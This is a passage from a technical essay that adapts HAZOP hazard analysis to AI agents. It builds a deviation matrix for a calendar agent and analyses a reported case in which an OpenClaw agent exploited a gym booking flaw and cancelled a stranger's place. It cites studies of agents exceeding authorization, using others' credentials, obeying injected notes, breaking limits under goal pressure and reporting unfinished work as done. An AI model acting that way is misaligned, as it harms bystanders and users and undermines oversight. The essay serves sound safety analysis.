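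The best evidence for examining each step is still the action error analysis at the Danish distillation plant, which used the same kind of node.

### Robots that work with people

A HAZOP team normally chooses the attributes itself, and a poor choice weakens the whole study. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes them from diagrams instead. UML, the Unified Modeling Language, is a standard notation for describing software and other systems. The method uses three of its diagrams:

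- A **use case** describes a service that the robot provides and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it.
- A **sequence diagram** shows the messages between the robot and a person. A message can be physical, such as a push on the handles.
- A **state machine** shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them.

One of the robots was a motorised walker that helps elderly patients stand up, walk and sit down. Before it helps a patient stand, its battery must hold enough charge to help them both stand and sit down again. Applying NO to this condition gives a robot that starts with too little charge. It stops partway and the patient may fall, most likely back onto the seat. The study recommends calculating the worst-case power use in advance and relying on the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. Applying OTHER THAN gives a robot that has enough charge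 but measures too little. It does not start, which confuses the patient but does not injure them.

The condition is a useful model for an agent because it covers returning to a safe position as well as doing the task. An agent with a spending limit might similarly need to reserve enough to undo a half-finished change.

Guiochet reports counts for three robots. The table combines the results from use cases and sequence diagrams.

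| | Robot that works beside factory staff | Robotic walker | Robot that carries boxes of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Interpreted deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

The box-carrying robot had the fewest interpretable deviations and the most hazards, so a long worksheet does not indicate a productive study. A different analyst examined each robot, which may partly explain the variation. Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. For the box-carrying robot, this leaves about two minutes per deviation, compared with four hours in the braking study, so the analyst must have dismissed most deviations very quickly.

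One analyst could do most of the work because the robot's designers and other experts, including doctors for the walker, had already helped draw or check the diagrams. The analyst listed any further assumptions for those experts to confirm.

For the walker, Guiochet compared HAZOP-UML with a preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler review that a safety analyst and robotics experts had carried out in a workshop. The workshop found 6 hazards. HAZOP-UML found those and 10 more, including that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency, which came from a single deviation in one use case. Analyzing the state machine produced another 215 deviations but no new hazards.

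The total of 16 includes only hazards that these two methods found, so it can't show how many both missed. The method deliberately leaves some hazards, such as electrocution, to existing standards. It misses others because the diagrams omit relevant details. For example, the diagrams don't include lighting, so the guidewords don't prompt anyone to ask what happens in a dark corridor.

### Systems that learn

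Data collected or labelled long before a machine-learning system goes into use may cause a deviation in that system. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the analysis into three levels. The paper applies this method, called HILLS, to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find its dock.

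The first level is the vehicle. If no camera data reaches the model, the vehicle may follow an erratic path, and acoustic guidance could serve as a backup. The second level is the development of the model, with nodes such as data collection and labelling. At this level, WRONG can mean a mislabelled image, which lowers the model's accuracy. The third level is the inside of the model, where a badly chosen setting in one layer can discard information in the picture. The example has 11 nodes across the three levels. Qi and colleagues call a problem at the lower two levels a "latent hazard" because it can do harm only through the vehicle.

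Linking the levels is harder. Qi and colleagues suggest that when the same guideword appears at two levels, the team should check whether one deviation causes the other. For example, "no action" by the vehicle might be connected with "no localisation" by the model. They acknowledge that this works only if the experts happened to choose the same word at both levels. They also sketch a probability network for the causes, using numbers that are only illustrative. The study demonstrates the method on one vehicle and doesn't compare it with another method.

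A team that builds an agent on another company's language model usually can't examine the model's training data or layers, so it couldn't analyze much of the lower two levels. Qi and colleagues allow a team to skip the lowest level if it has found and dealt with all the hazards at the higher levels, but the team would have no way of knowing that it had found them all.

### Ethical hazards

Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, changed what counts as a deviation. In their EHAZOP method, part of the X-HAZOP family, a deviation is a departure from what the user expects rather than from what the designer intended, so a robot can deviate even when it works exactly as designed. For instance, a team might ask what would happen if a function had less autonomy than the user expected.

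Five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis tried the method on Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. Using the guideword MORE, they identified loss of privacy, addiction to the robot and erosion of the user's confidence, and using OPPOSITE, they identified deception and loss of trust. Some of the hazards they found, including the erosion of confidence, were missing from the standard lists of ethical hazards. They ran out of time before trying every combination of guideword and function.

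The participants thought that many of the hazards would have gone unnoticed without the method, and that the discussion after the guidewords was the most useful part. This agrees with Pumfrey's conclusion, but only five people took part. Menon and Rainer call the workshop a proof of concept. They also tested a related method for critiquing fiction, and the ethical version's definition of REVERSE still refers to "the writer's assumed intent", a small slip that shows how easily a guideword can keep a meaning from another subject.

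The user's expectations are a sensible standard for an agent too. The agent that deleted a team meeting to free an afternoon may have stayed within its designer's intent, but its user did not expect the deletion.

### The factory vehicle

Colin Chambers, of the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adapted HAZOP and three other methods to a self-driving factory vehicle that carries materials between machines without following a fixed track. An AI system makes all the vehicle's steering and speed decisions from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) shows five rows of the HAZOP worksheet, each with a new guideword.

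In the first row, the node is the navigation system, the attribute is sensor input and the guideword is Misinterpretation. The deviation is that the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space. Glare or a miscalibrated sensor could cause this. The vehicle might then hit a person or a fixed structure, or stop the production line. The existing safeguards include a remote override and emergency stop buttons, both of which depend on somebody noticing the problem in time. The recommendations are to check the sensor data in real time and to test the vehicle in every environment it is likely to encounter.

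An analyst could have reached this row with the old guidewords, since applying OTHER THAN to sensor input leads to the same question. Overconfidence is roughly MORE applied to the model's confidence. Drift is a larger addition, because the old guidewords have no term for performance that slowly gets worse.

But the new words name faults that AI engineers already know about, so they work more like a checklist, which is a helpful reminder for a team of traditional engineers. For example, the Drift row lists "concept drift" as one cause, meaning a change in the world that makes the model's training out of date, so the cause more or less repeats the guideword. NO and MORE don't name a particular fault, so they can lead a team to one that nobody has catalogued.

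Chambers describes the worksheet as "conceptual" and the approach as an initial step, and the slides do not necessarily reflect HSE policy. The study left out hardware faults and faults that cross between hardware and software, although the braking study had found that separating hardware and software faults did not work. The study then estimated accident frequencies from the vehicle's layers of protection. Chambers warns that reassessing the vehicle at fixed intervals, or after particular events, can miss risks that change as the AI system's performance drifts.

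### An intelligent attacker

Cyber HAZOP applies the HAZOP workshop to the computers that control an industrial plant. It can follow an ordinary HAZOP as a separate exercise, with IT staff on the team. The nodes are "zones", which are groups of control equipment, and "conduits", which are the communication links between them. For each node, the team identifies realistic threats, considers known vulnerabilities and countermeasures, and rates the risk by severity and likelihood.

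The worksheet looks much the same, but some of the usual reasoning fails when there is an attacker. A team can often set aside an accident that needs two unrelated equipment faults in the same minute, because that coincidence is unlikely. An attacker can cause both deliberately, for example by opening a valve and freezing the level reading on the operator's screen. Past failure rates are also a poor guide to likelihood, because an intruder may start by disabling an alarm that has worked for twenty years.

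HILLS handles attacks with the guideword PERTURBED, for data that an outsider has altered. This reminds the team that attackers exist, but it treats an attack as another deviation of a single node, while a capable attacker would combine several deviations.

An agent may try one route after another until it finishes a task, without any intent to cause harm. If two permissions that look harmless together open a way around a rule, such an agent is more likely to find it than chance would suggest. A team should therefore be slow to dismiss the combination as improbable.

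### Describing the system

The worksheet columns hardly changed in any of these adaptations. Most of the effort went into describing the system and choosing guidewords to fit the description, and mistakes in either carried through to the results. In the aircraft study, the drawing software limited how many flows could meet at one box, so the designers had split some functions into several boxes. Pumfrey found that analysing those boxes produced almost nothing useful.

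These adaptations have had little testing. SHARD and HAZOP-UML were tried on several systems by their developers, but HILLS and the HSE guidewords have only one worked example each, and the only published EHAZOP results come from one workshop. Nobody tracked these systems in service to count the hazards that the guidewords had missed, unlike the Danish team, which had begun to do this for its plant.

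Describing the system is especially difficult when users can ask it for almost anything. *ARGOS* (2026), which proposes a new method for robots, criticises recent hazard analyses that start from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift". A robot that follows instructions in ordinary language has no such list, because each instruction can create a new behaviour. Likewise, no set of use cases could cover everything a user might want from the calendar agent. Its tools are easier to list because there are only three.

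## Turning an agent's tool calls into a list of deviations

An agent does harm mainly through its tool calls, so they are a natural place to start a HAZOP. In HAZOP-UML, Guiochet applied guidewords to the messages between a robot and a person, which resemble tool calls in that each has a sender, a recipient, contents and a place in a sequence. The method below is based on HAZOP-UML and the other published adaptations of HAZOP. No engineering team has tested it on an agent.

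No HAZOP of a language-model agent has been published. The closest hazard analysis is Doshi and colleagues' analysis of the calendar agent, which uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions in a system of controllers and feedback. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among the risk-management methods for systems that rely on language models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a 90-minute exercise that tests how well a person understands a system. The person goes through the system with the words No, Partial, Wrong Level, Deferred, Assumed and As-If, looking for unrecorded objections to the claim that it is safe.

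### The nodes

The agent loop gives six nodes.

| Node | What should happen | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the task | The model receives the request and any standing rules | The user asks why a program is slow, and the agent rewrites it |
| Planning | The model works out which steps to take | The plan depends on access that the user has not given |
| Tool call | The model requests an action and the harness runs it | The call changes the wrong event |
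| Reading the result | The model takes in what the tool returned | The agent obeys an instruction that a stranger wrote in a calendar entry |
| Delegation | The agent passes part of the task to another agent | Each of two agents spends the whole budget |
| Stopping | The agent ends the run and reports what it did | The agent reports success on unfinished work |

Most of these examples resemble behaviour that researchers now test for. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued real coding sessions with only "how" and "why" questions. Some models treated the questions as instructions and made changes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test for the reading and stopping nodes, which checks whether an agent obeys someone else's note over the user's message and whether it claims to have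 finished when it has not.

Delegation needs its own node because a problem there may not show up in any one agent's calls. In a simulation in *EAIR* (2026), several agents could pay compensation to customers. Each could approve up to $20 by itself, and they shared a cap of $40 a quarter. They exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 episodes, and in 47 of those, every payment was within the paying agent's own limit. The agents had access to the cap but did not reliably apply it to the next payment.

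Planning is the hardest node to examine, because the team can see only what the model writes down of its plan. A bad plan does no harm until the agent acts on it, so if time is short, the team can examine the tool calls first and return to the plan when looking for causes.

### A design intent with two parts

Suppose the calendar agent has found that a noon appointment clashes with a meeting between the user, Bob and two colleagues. A design intent that covers only the result might be that the user is free at noon and everyone at the meeting knows about the change. The agent could satisfy this by cutting the meeting to zero minutes and emailing everyone to say so. The team would then have no deviation to record, because guidewords can only vary what the intent contains. The intent needs a second part:

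- **Result:** The user is free at noon tomorrow, and Bob and the two colleagues know when the meeting will take place.
- **Allowed means:** Once the user agrees, the agent moves that one meeting to three o'clock, using the user's own access. It then sends each of the others one email, which gives the new time and nothing private.

The zero-minute meeting is now a deviation, because the agent may change only the time. The rules that Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing in software also limit how the agent may carry out its task.

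*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the result from the means. Each of its 286 test tasks has a "contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorize. In one task, the user asks an agent to find out why a program will not compile, and to consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but it also posts some of the user's sensitive code to the forum. Across all the tasks, four recent models completed 6,327 runs and overstepped their authorization in 19.1% of them, which a test of completion alone would have missed. The sandbox left the unauthorized actions technically possible, on the principle that being able to delete a file does not give an agent permission to do so.

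The contracts list forbidden actions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect an unauthorized action missing from the list. A HAZOP team should list the allowed actions instead. Any other action then counts as a deviation, even if nobody on the team anticipated it.

One drawback of this approach is that harmless improvisation also counts as a deviation. If the meeting room is taken at three o'clock and the agent books the one next door, the team has to work through the consequences before it can dismiss the case. Listing the allowed means is also much easier for an agent with a narrow job. Doshi and colleagues chose a task-specific agent because a general-purpose one has too wide a scope for anyone to state its safety requirements precisely. For a general-purpose agent, a team might have to state the allowed uses of each tool, because it can't list the allowed means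 for each task.

### The attributes of a tool call

Seven attributes cover most of what can go wrong with a call.

- **Tool chosen:** which function the agent calls.
- **Target:** the object or person that the call affects.
- **Arguments:** the other details of the request, such as the new time of a meeting.
- **Authority used:** whose permission or credentials the call relies on.
- **Order and timing:** when the call runs, by the clock and relative to other calls.
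- **Number:** how many times the agent makes the call.
- **Data passed on:** what information the call gives to somebody else.

Guiochet gives a robot's message five attributes: its order (which includes how often it occurs), its timing, its sender and receiver, any condition that must hold before it is sent, and its arguments. Most of the agent's list comes from rearranging these. Authority and data passed on need separate entries because they matter more for an agent than for a robotic walker or a factory robot.

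In computer security, whether to allow a request commonly depends on who is asking, what they want to do, to which object, and in what environment. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based a test for coding agents on these four factors. They varied only the last three, because the agent always acted for the same user. In other settings, an agent's identity may change partway through a task. Lim and Neo set up sessions in which the agent had to submit code, the server rejected its credential, and a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. Occasionally, a model used the colleague's credential. The tool, target and arguments were all as intended, so a team would find this deviation only by considering the authority attribute.

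Deviations in the order and number of tool calls cover what *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) calls operational failures. An agent that releases software should test the new version, scan it for security problems and obtain a person's approval before deploying it. It could instead deploy first, or use one approval for two releases. The paper proposes software that blocks actions the workflow does not permit at that point. Such software would not stop a permitted call with a password in its arguments, so a team also has to examine the data that calls pass on.

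It can be hard to say how much data the user has allowed an agent to pass on. In one task from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought the extra details went beyond the request, while the AI judge classed them as ordinary context. A team that writes "the new time and nothing private" in the design intent may disagree in the same way about whether the email can mention the room.

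### The matrix

Eight guidewords apply to these attributes: OTHER THAN, AS WELL AS, NO, MORE, PART OF, REVERSE, EARLY and LATE. PART OF covers most of what LESS would cover, and the words for order and time also cover BEFORE and AFTER. The tables use the calendar agent's task to give a deviation for each useful pair of attribute and guideword. Each table omits attributes for which none of its guidewords is useful.

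| Attribute | OTHER THAN | AS WELL AS |
|---|---|---|
| Tool chosen | Emails everyone to call the meeting off and leaves the event alone | Moves the meeting, then emails the clinic to confirm the appointment |
| Target | Moves the appointment instead of the meeting | Also moves a colleague's three o'clock call, to make room |
| Arguments | Cuts the meeting to zero minutes | Moves the meeting and also makes it shorter |
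| Authority used | Makes the change through Bob's account | Also makes the user the meeting's organiser, so that the calendar allows the change |
| Data passed on | Gives Bob an invented reason for the move | Tells Bob the new time and also what the appointment is for |

In nine of the ten cells, the user ends up free at noon. In the tenth, the agent moves the appointment, which ends the clash but leaves the user in the meeting. A check that the user is free at noon would pass those nine, even though the agent used means the user had not allowed. This is why these two guidewords find most of the unintended means. OTHER THAN replaces the permitted route with a different one, and AS WELL AS adds an effect nobody asked for. The leaked medical appointment from the first description of this agent is in the bottom right cell.

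Ji and colleagues measured a similar pair of errors in 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of a project. They counted a "wrong target" when the agent acted on something other than the intended object, which is OTHER THAN applied to the target. They counted "overscope" when the action was broader or more destructive than necessary, which corresponds to AS WELL AS or MORE. They kept the environment the same while making the instruction vaguer, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one".

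| Of the runs in which the agent acted | Exact target named | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Overscope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Some runs had both errors, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The test used older or smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and current ones may do better. Naming the target exactly prevented most wrong-target errors, but nearly a third of those runs still had overscope. Tightening the instruction to fix an OTHER THAN deviation may therefore not also fix an AS WELL AS deviation.

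The next three guidewords mostly produce work that is missing, excessive or incomplete.

| Attribute | NO | MORE | PART OF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool chosen | Makes no change but reports that it did | – | Moves the meeting but emails nobody |
| Target | Names no event, and the tool changes the next one in the list | – | Updates the user's calendar but not the others' |
| Arguments | Leaves the new time blank | Moves the meeting by three days instead of three hours | Changes only the end time, so the meeting runs from noon to four |
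| Authority used | Moves the meeting after the user has said no | Uses an administrator's access when the user's own would do | Has the user's agreement but not Bob's, where it needs both |
| Number | – | Sends Bob the same email five times | Emails Bob but neither colleague |
| Data passed on | Sends Bob an empty email | – | Says that the meeting has moved, but not when |

Someone who looks at the calendar or the sent emails would notice most of these deviations. In the authority row, however, the meeting moves correctly and only the permission is wrong, so these cells contain unintended means as well.

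The last three guidewords deal with direction and time, and they leave most of the matrix empty.

| Attribute | REVERSE | EARLY | LATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Swaps the start and end times | – | – |
| Authority used | Obeys a note from Bob in the calendar entry over the user's request | – | Relies on approval that the user gave for an earlier change |
| Order and timing | Emails everyone, then finds that the calendar has refused the change | Moves the meeting before the user has answered | Emails Bob at ten past twelve, when he is already in the meeting room |
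| Data passed on | – | – | Gives Bob a time based on an out-of-date list of events |

They still add cases that the other guide words would probably miss. In two of the LATE cells, the agent relies on an approval or a list that was valid when the agent received it but is now out of date. A team that asked only whether the agent had approval, or had checked the calendar, would answer yes and miss the problem.

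### Goal pressure as a cause

After filling in a cell, the team looks for causes. One cause that affects agents but not equipment such as pumps is **goal pressure**, where a deviation becomes more likely because it helps to complete the task or make it look complete. For example, an agent whose first call fails may well try something else because its task is still unfinished.

The team should therefore ask of each cell why an agent pursuing the goal would produce that deviation. An ordinary slip can explain swapped start and end times, but hardly a zero-minute meeting, which nobody would expect from a faulty calendar. Suppose the calendar blocks the agent from moving the meeting because the user is not its organiser. The agent could then finish the task by cutting the meeting to zero minutes, using Bob's account or changing the organiser. The block makes each of these deviations more likely,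 so the team cannot estimate their likelihood from how often they occur when everything works.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on simulated economic decisions, such as trading, setting wages and giving financial advice. In 258 of the 828 cases, the agent had a performance target and nobody asked it to break a rule. The models broke one anyway in 10.1% to 29.5% of the decisions they carried out. One group of cases limited how much of a risky asset the agent could hold. When given only a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their decisions, and two more did so in over 30%. All eight models refused when the user asked them outright to exceed it.

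In a HAZOP meeting, someone may suggest testing a cell by telling the agent to take the forbidden action. A refusal would not show that the cell is safe, because the same model might take that action unprompted to meet a goal. The team would need to give the agent the goal, block the permitted route and watch what it does.

Stronger pressure to meet performance targets may make agents more likely to exceed a payment cap. In the compensation simulation in *EAIR*, the agents' combined payments broke the cap in 70.0% of episodes under mild pressure and 86.7% under strong pressure. The stronger condition changed the wording of the prompt, the consequences on the agents' dashboard and the manager's warnings all at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The agents met their service targets 7.3% of the time in both conditions, so the extra money achieved nothing by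 the simulation's own measure.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) suggests that as goals become more specific and tasks longer, a model may start to treat a firm limit as a negotiable obstacle and justify violating it as a compromise for the user's benefit. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) hypothesizes that an agent under pressure mistakes a justified refusal for a failure, which would affect the stopping node most.

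The team should also record where the pressure on the agent comes from. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives each scenario two versions. In one, the user demands a particular result, such as a statistically significant finding. In the other, the prompt only mentions that passing the checking program would make acceptance likely. Rewording the request may be enough if an agent falsifies data only in the first version, but if it also does so in the second, the remedy has to lie outside the prompt.

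Some models resist pressure to break a rule. *GAIN* (2026) compared people and language models on decisions where following a rule would hinder a goal. Under pressure, GPT-5 referred the decision to somebody else in 54% to 72% of cases, up from 31.3% without it. People broke the rule about twice as often when offered a personal benefit, while the leading models almost never did. Goal pressure is therefore a reason to examine a cell closely, but its effect depends on the model and the kind of pressure.

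Many deviations have more ordinary causes. The wrong targets in the maintenance tasks came mainly from vague instructions, which left the agent to guess. Zhang and colleagues list 14 situations that can lead an agent beyond its authorization, based on earlier research and 44 real cases. They include:

- an instruction that gives the outcome but not how far to go
- an old instruction that still seems to apply
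- an urgent item that is next to the one the user asked about
- a permitted route that takes more steps than an unauthorized shortcut

The last of these is a very plain form of goal pressure. Only two of the 14 situations involve an attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than when they encountered malicious text meant to misdirect them (17.6%). The list could serve as a checklist of causes, much like the one that helped the Danish engineers late in their sessions. Zhang and colleagues regard it as a starting point, because some of the situations are based on only a few real cases.

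### Counting and pruning the cells

The calendar agent works alone, so it has no delegation node. With 5 nodes, 7 attributes and 8 guidewords, its matrix has 5 × 7 × 8 = 280 cells. Adding a delegation node would bring this to 336. Examining the agent's three tools separately would instead replace one node with three, giving 392 cells. These figures cover only single deviations, and combinations would add far more.

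The time this takes depends on how thoroughly the team works. The study of the box-carrying robot took about two minutes per deviation, and at that pace 280 cells would take a little over nine hours. The computer-assisted braking study took four hours per deviation, which would mean 1,120 hours for the same cells. Most teams would therefore want to remove some cells before the meeting.

Many of the 280 cells have no sensible meaning. For the tool-call node, 31 of the 56 cells have an entry in the tables. The other nodes should have more empty cells, since the attributes describe a tool call and fit steps such as receiving a task less well. In Guiochet's three robot studies, the analysts could interpret about 45%, 30% and 6% of the deviations. At those rates, 17 to 127 of the 280 cells would be interpretable.

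Other cells repeat each other. For example, MORE and AS WELL AS, applied to the target, might both suggest that the agent moves every meeting in a weekly series. A tool's properties rule out still more cells. A tool that only lists events cannot move the wrong one, so the team can concentrate on whose access it uses and what happens to the information it returns.

Pruning by past experience is riskier, because a pair that yields little for one system can reveal a hazard in another. For the robot that works beside factory staff, the analyst considered AS WELL AS for the arguments of 71 messages and found a meaning for only 2. The same pair leads to the leaked medical appointment for the calendar agent, which writes emails from whatever is in the model's input.

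Removing repeats can also cause a team to miss a hazard. In the study of the robotic walker, 88 deviations in the use cases and sequence diagrams led to the patient falling because of the robot, so the analyst could have skipped dozens of them and still found that hazard. But only one deviation led to the robot obstructing medical staff in an emergency, and nothing distinguished it from the others before the analysis. A team should therefore merge two cells only after writing down both deviations and checking that they have the same consequences.

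A team can leave a cell empty without deciding to, because the design intent doesn't specify what the guide word would change. Guiochet's analyst never used "less often than intended" for the factory robot because the diagrams did not specify how often any message should occur. Likewise, if the calendar agent's design intent did not limit it to one email per person, applying MORE to the number of emails would not produce a deviation. An empty cell may mean that the team should add something to the intent.

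The kind of tool should also influence which cells stay. Ji and colleagues found overscope in at most 37.6% of runs where the task was to change one contained object, such as a file or a project branch. The rate was 59.8% for tasks involving live deployments and network traffic, and 77.2% for shared infrastructure and monitoring, although only a few tasks were in that last group. Because changing a shared setting affects everything that depends on it, the team should keep every AS WELL AS and MORE cell for tools that can change one, even if the instruction looks precise.

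A language model could quickly draft entries for the whole matrix, though many might be invalid, as in the chemical-plant test by Lee and colleagues. It is safer to let a model add entries than remove them. A bad suggestion wastes a minute or two of the team's time, but the team will never discuss a cell that the model wrongly removes.

Whoever removes a cell should record the reason, because the reason may stop being true. Suppose the team removes "makes the change through Bob's account" because the agent has only the user's login. If a developer later gives the agent access to a shared folder where Bob keeps his password, the team needs to put that cell back.

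## A worked study of an agent that books a gym class

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI agent trying to get its user into a gym class had found a flaw in the gym's booking system and had removed a stranger from a waitlist. The incident is a good case for trying out the matrix of guidewords and attributes because the task was small and ordinary, and the agent's messages show roughly what it did and in what order.

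### The incident

The user was Andrew Bird, whom Men's Fitness identifies as head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company. He used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw acts without waiting for a prompt and is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including email, calendar and other programs. Bird's agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model.

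In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird writes that the classes filled up fast and he was tired of refreshing the page, so he asked the agent to book for him. The agent found that it could reserve places months before the gym meant to release them, and it did so.

Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), the agent replied that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by cancelling that of the person in first place. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it wrote. Bird asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it could not. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that the agent then apologised for making a live call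 when it should have used a dry run, a rehearsal that changes nothing. Bird later had it write to the software company about the flaw.

Most of this rests on evidence from one person, Bird, who supplied the chat logs and screenshots that ABC relied on. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, notes that many online readers doubted the story because Bird works for a company that sells AI products. Neither Anthropic nor the software company had answered requests for comment when Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* appeared. In his own post, written in the spring, Bird mentions only that the agent *could* cancel other members' places. The claim that it did so comes from the August report.

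A later experiment makes the story more plausible. Aikido, a security firm, built an imitation booking site with the two weaknesses described in the reports. The site enforced its seven-day booking limit only in the web page, and its server let any member cancel anyone's reservation. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports that the same model, running in OpenClaw, booked beyond the limit in 9 of 10 runs. In 2 runs it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking before stopping by itself. None of the prompts included an instruction to exploit a weakness.

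These rates probably overstate the risk from an ordinary request. All ten opening prompts told the model to examine the site's inner workings, and Aikido published no comparison with a plain request to book a class. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) adds that the researchers ran the model without extended reasoning and thought it would have refused more often with it. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually reject this kind of behaviour. Still, Opus 4.6 was evidently capable of what Bird described.

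### The design intent

The company behind the harness or the booking software could more realistically hold one study for booking tasks in general, since a single gym class wouldn't justify a meeting of five to eight people. The team would need someone who knows what the agent can do, a web security engineer, and someone who regularly books classes and so knows about the booking window and the waitlist.

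Bird's request specified only a result. The team would have to write down the means as well:

- **Result:** The user has a place in the class he asked for, or knows that none is available.
- **Allowed means:** The agent uses the user's own account and the functions that the website offers to every member. It books one place, for the user, once the booking window has opened. If the class is full, it joins the waitlist. It does not change anyone else's booking.

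The question about the waitlist needs a separate intent, because it asks for information:

- **Result:** The user knows whether the gym's rules let him move up.
- **Allowed means:** The agent reads the rules and the user's own position. It changes nothing.

The allowed means should leave room for some clever solutions. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) quotes Anthropic on a test in which the model was supposed to refuse to change a basic economy flight, because the airline did not allow changes to such tickets. The model upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flight, which Anthropic considered legitimate. The gym agent's intent similarly allows it, for example, to check for cancelled places in the middle of the night. It could not book months ahead, because the gym did not offer that to its members.

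### "No place is available" as an acceptable result

The team would record every ending that counts as the agent working properly.

| Ending | What must be true | What the agent tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Booked | The user holds one place, and the agent booked it within the window | The class and time |
| Waitlisted | The class is full and the user is on its list | His position, and when the agent will check again |
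| No place is available | The agent tried when the window opened and checked for cancellations until the class began | Why it failed, and when booking opens for the next class |
| No way to move up | The user is still fourth, and nobody has lost a place | That he can move up only if another member cancels |

Without the last two entries, a full class would count as a failure, and the agent would have a reason to keep looking for ways to get a place. The two entries also remove a reason to experiment with the waitlist, since "you are still fourth" fully answers Bird's question.

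The condition for "no place is available" is meant to prevent the opposite mistake, stopping too early. An agent that gave up as soon as it saw a full class would miss a permitted way to get a place. It could wait for the next booking window and book within a second of its opening, faster than most people can. The waitlist offered no such option, and Bird could only wait.

### The worksheet

The gym's actual booking window is not public, so the worksheet uses the seven-day window from Aikido's imitation site. It describes the safeguards as they would have looked to a team that had never seen the server's code.

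| Guideword and attribute | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY + order and timing | Books a class before its window opens | The class fills up fast once booking opens | Other members lose their chance at the place; the gym may suspend the user | The website hides later dates, but the server may still accept them | Make the harness reject bookings more than seven days ahead |
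| MORE + number | Books every morning class it can find | The request sets no limit | Places go unused, and the user may owe fees for missed classes | None known | Limit the number of bookings the user can hold at once |
| OTHER THAN + tool chosen | Sends its own requests to the server instead of using the website | The agent can write and run programs, and the website blocks the booking | Limits that exist only in the web page no longer apply | None known | Give the agent only three functions: list classes, book for the user, cancel the user's booking |
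| OTHER THAN + target | Cancels another member's place | Someone ahead must leave before the user can move up | A stranger misses the class | The server may check who holds a booking; untested | Make the cancel function accept only the user's bookings; ask the software company about the server |
| NO + authority used | Changes the waitlist when the user only asked whether a move was possible | The agent treats a question as an instruction | The user becomes responsible for a change he never approved | The user reads the agent's messages, but only afterwards | Block all changes until the user approves a specific one |
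| AS WELL AS + tool chosen | Tries a function on a live booking to see whether it works | The agent has no practice copy of the system | The test does the harm it was checking for | None known | Block test calls that change live records; accept "I could not find out" as an answer |
| REVERSE + order and timing | Makes a change, then looks for a way to undo it | The system may allow a cancellation but not its reversal | The agent cannot restore the stranger's place | Gym staff may be able to restore it | Require a known way to undo each change before making it; alert the gym if one goes wrong |
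| MORE + number | Keeps trying to book a full class every few seconds | Only a booking counts as success | The site slows down or locks the user's account | The site may limit repeated requests | Check once an hour, then report that no place is available |
| PART OF + data passed on | Tells the user he has moved up, but not that someone lost a place | The agent reports only on the goal | The user does not know there is anything to put right | The user could read the full record of calls | Have the harness list every change from its own records |

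The last two deviations do not appear in the accounts of the incident, in which the agent told Bird about the stranger straight away. Both still belong in the worksheet because a team doing the analysis beforehand would have had no reason to leave them out.

### Which rows depend on hindsight

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the event to 30 April 2026, but it may have happened earlier that month, because Bird's post treats Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model as that week's news. To keep the test fair, the verdicts below therefore count only what was public by 8 March and anything a gym member could see on the website. This excludes ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May, in which Australia's cyber security agency and its foreign partners warned about agents with misaligned goals.

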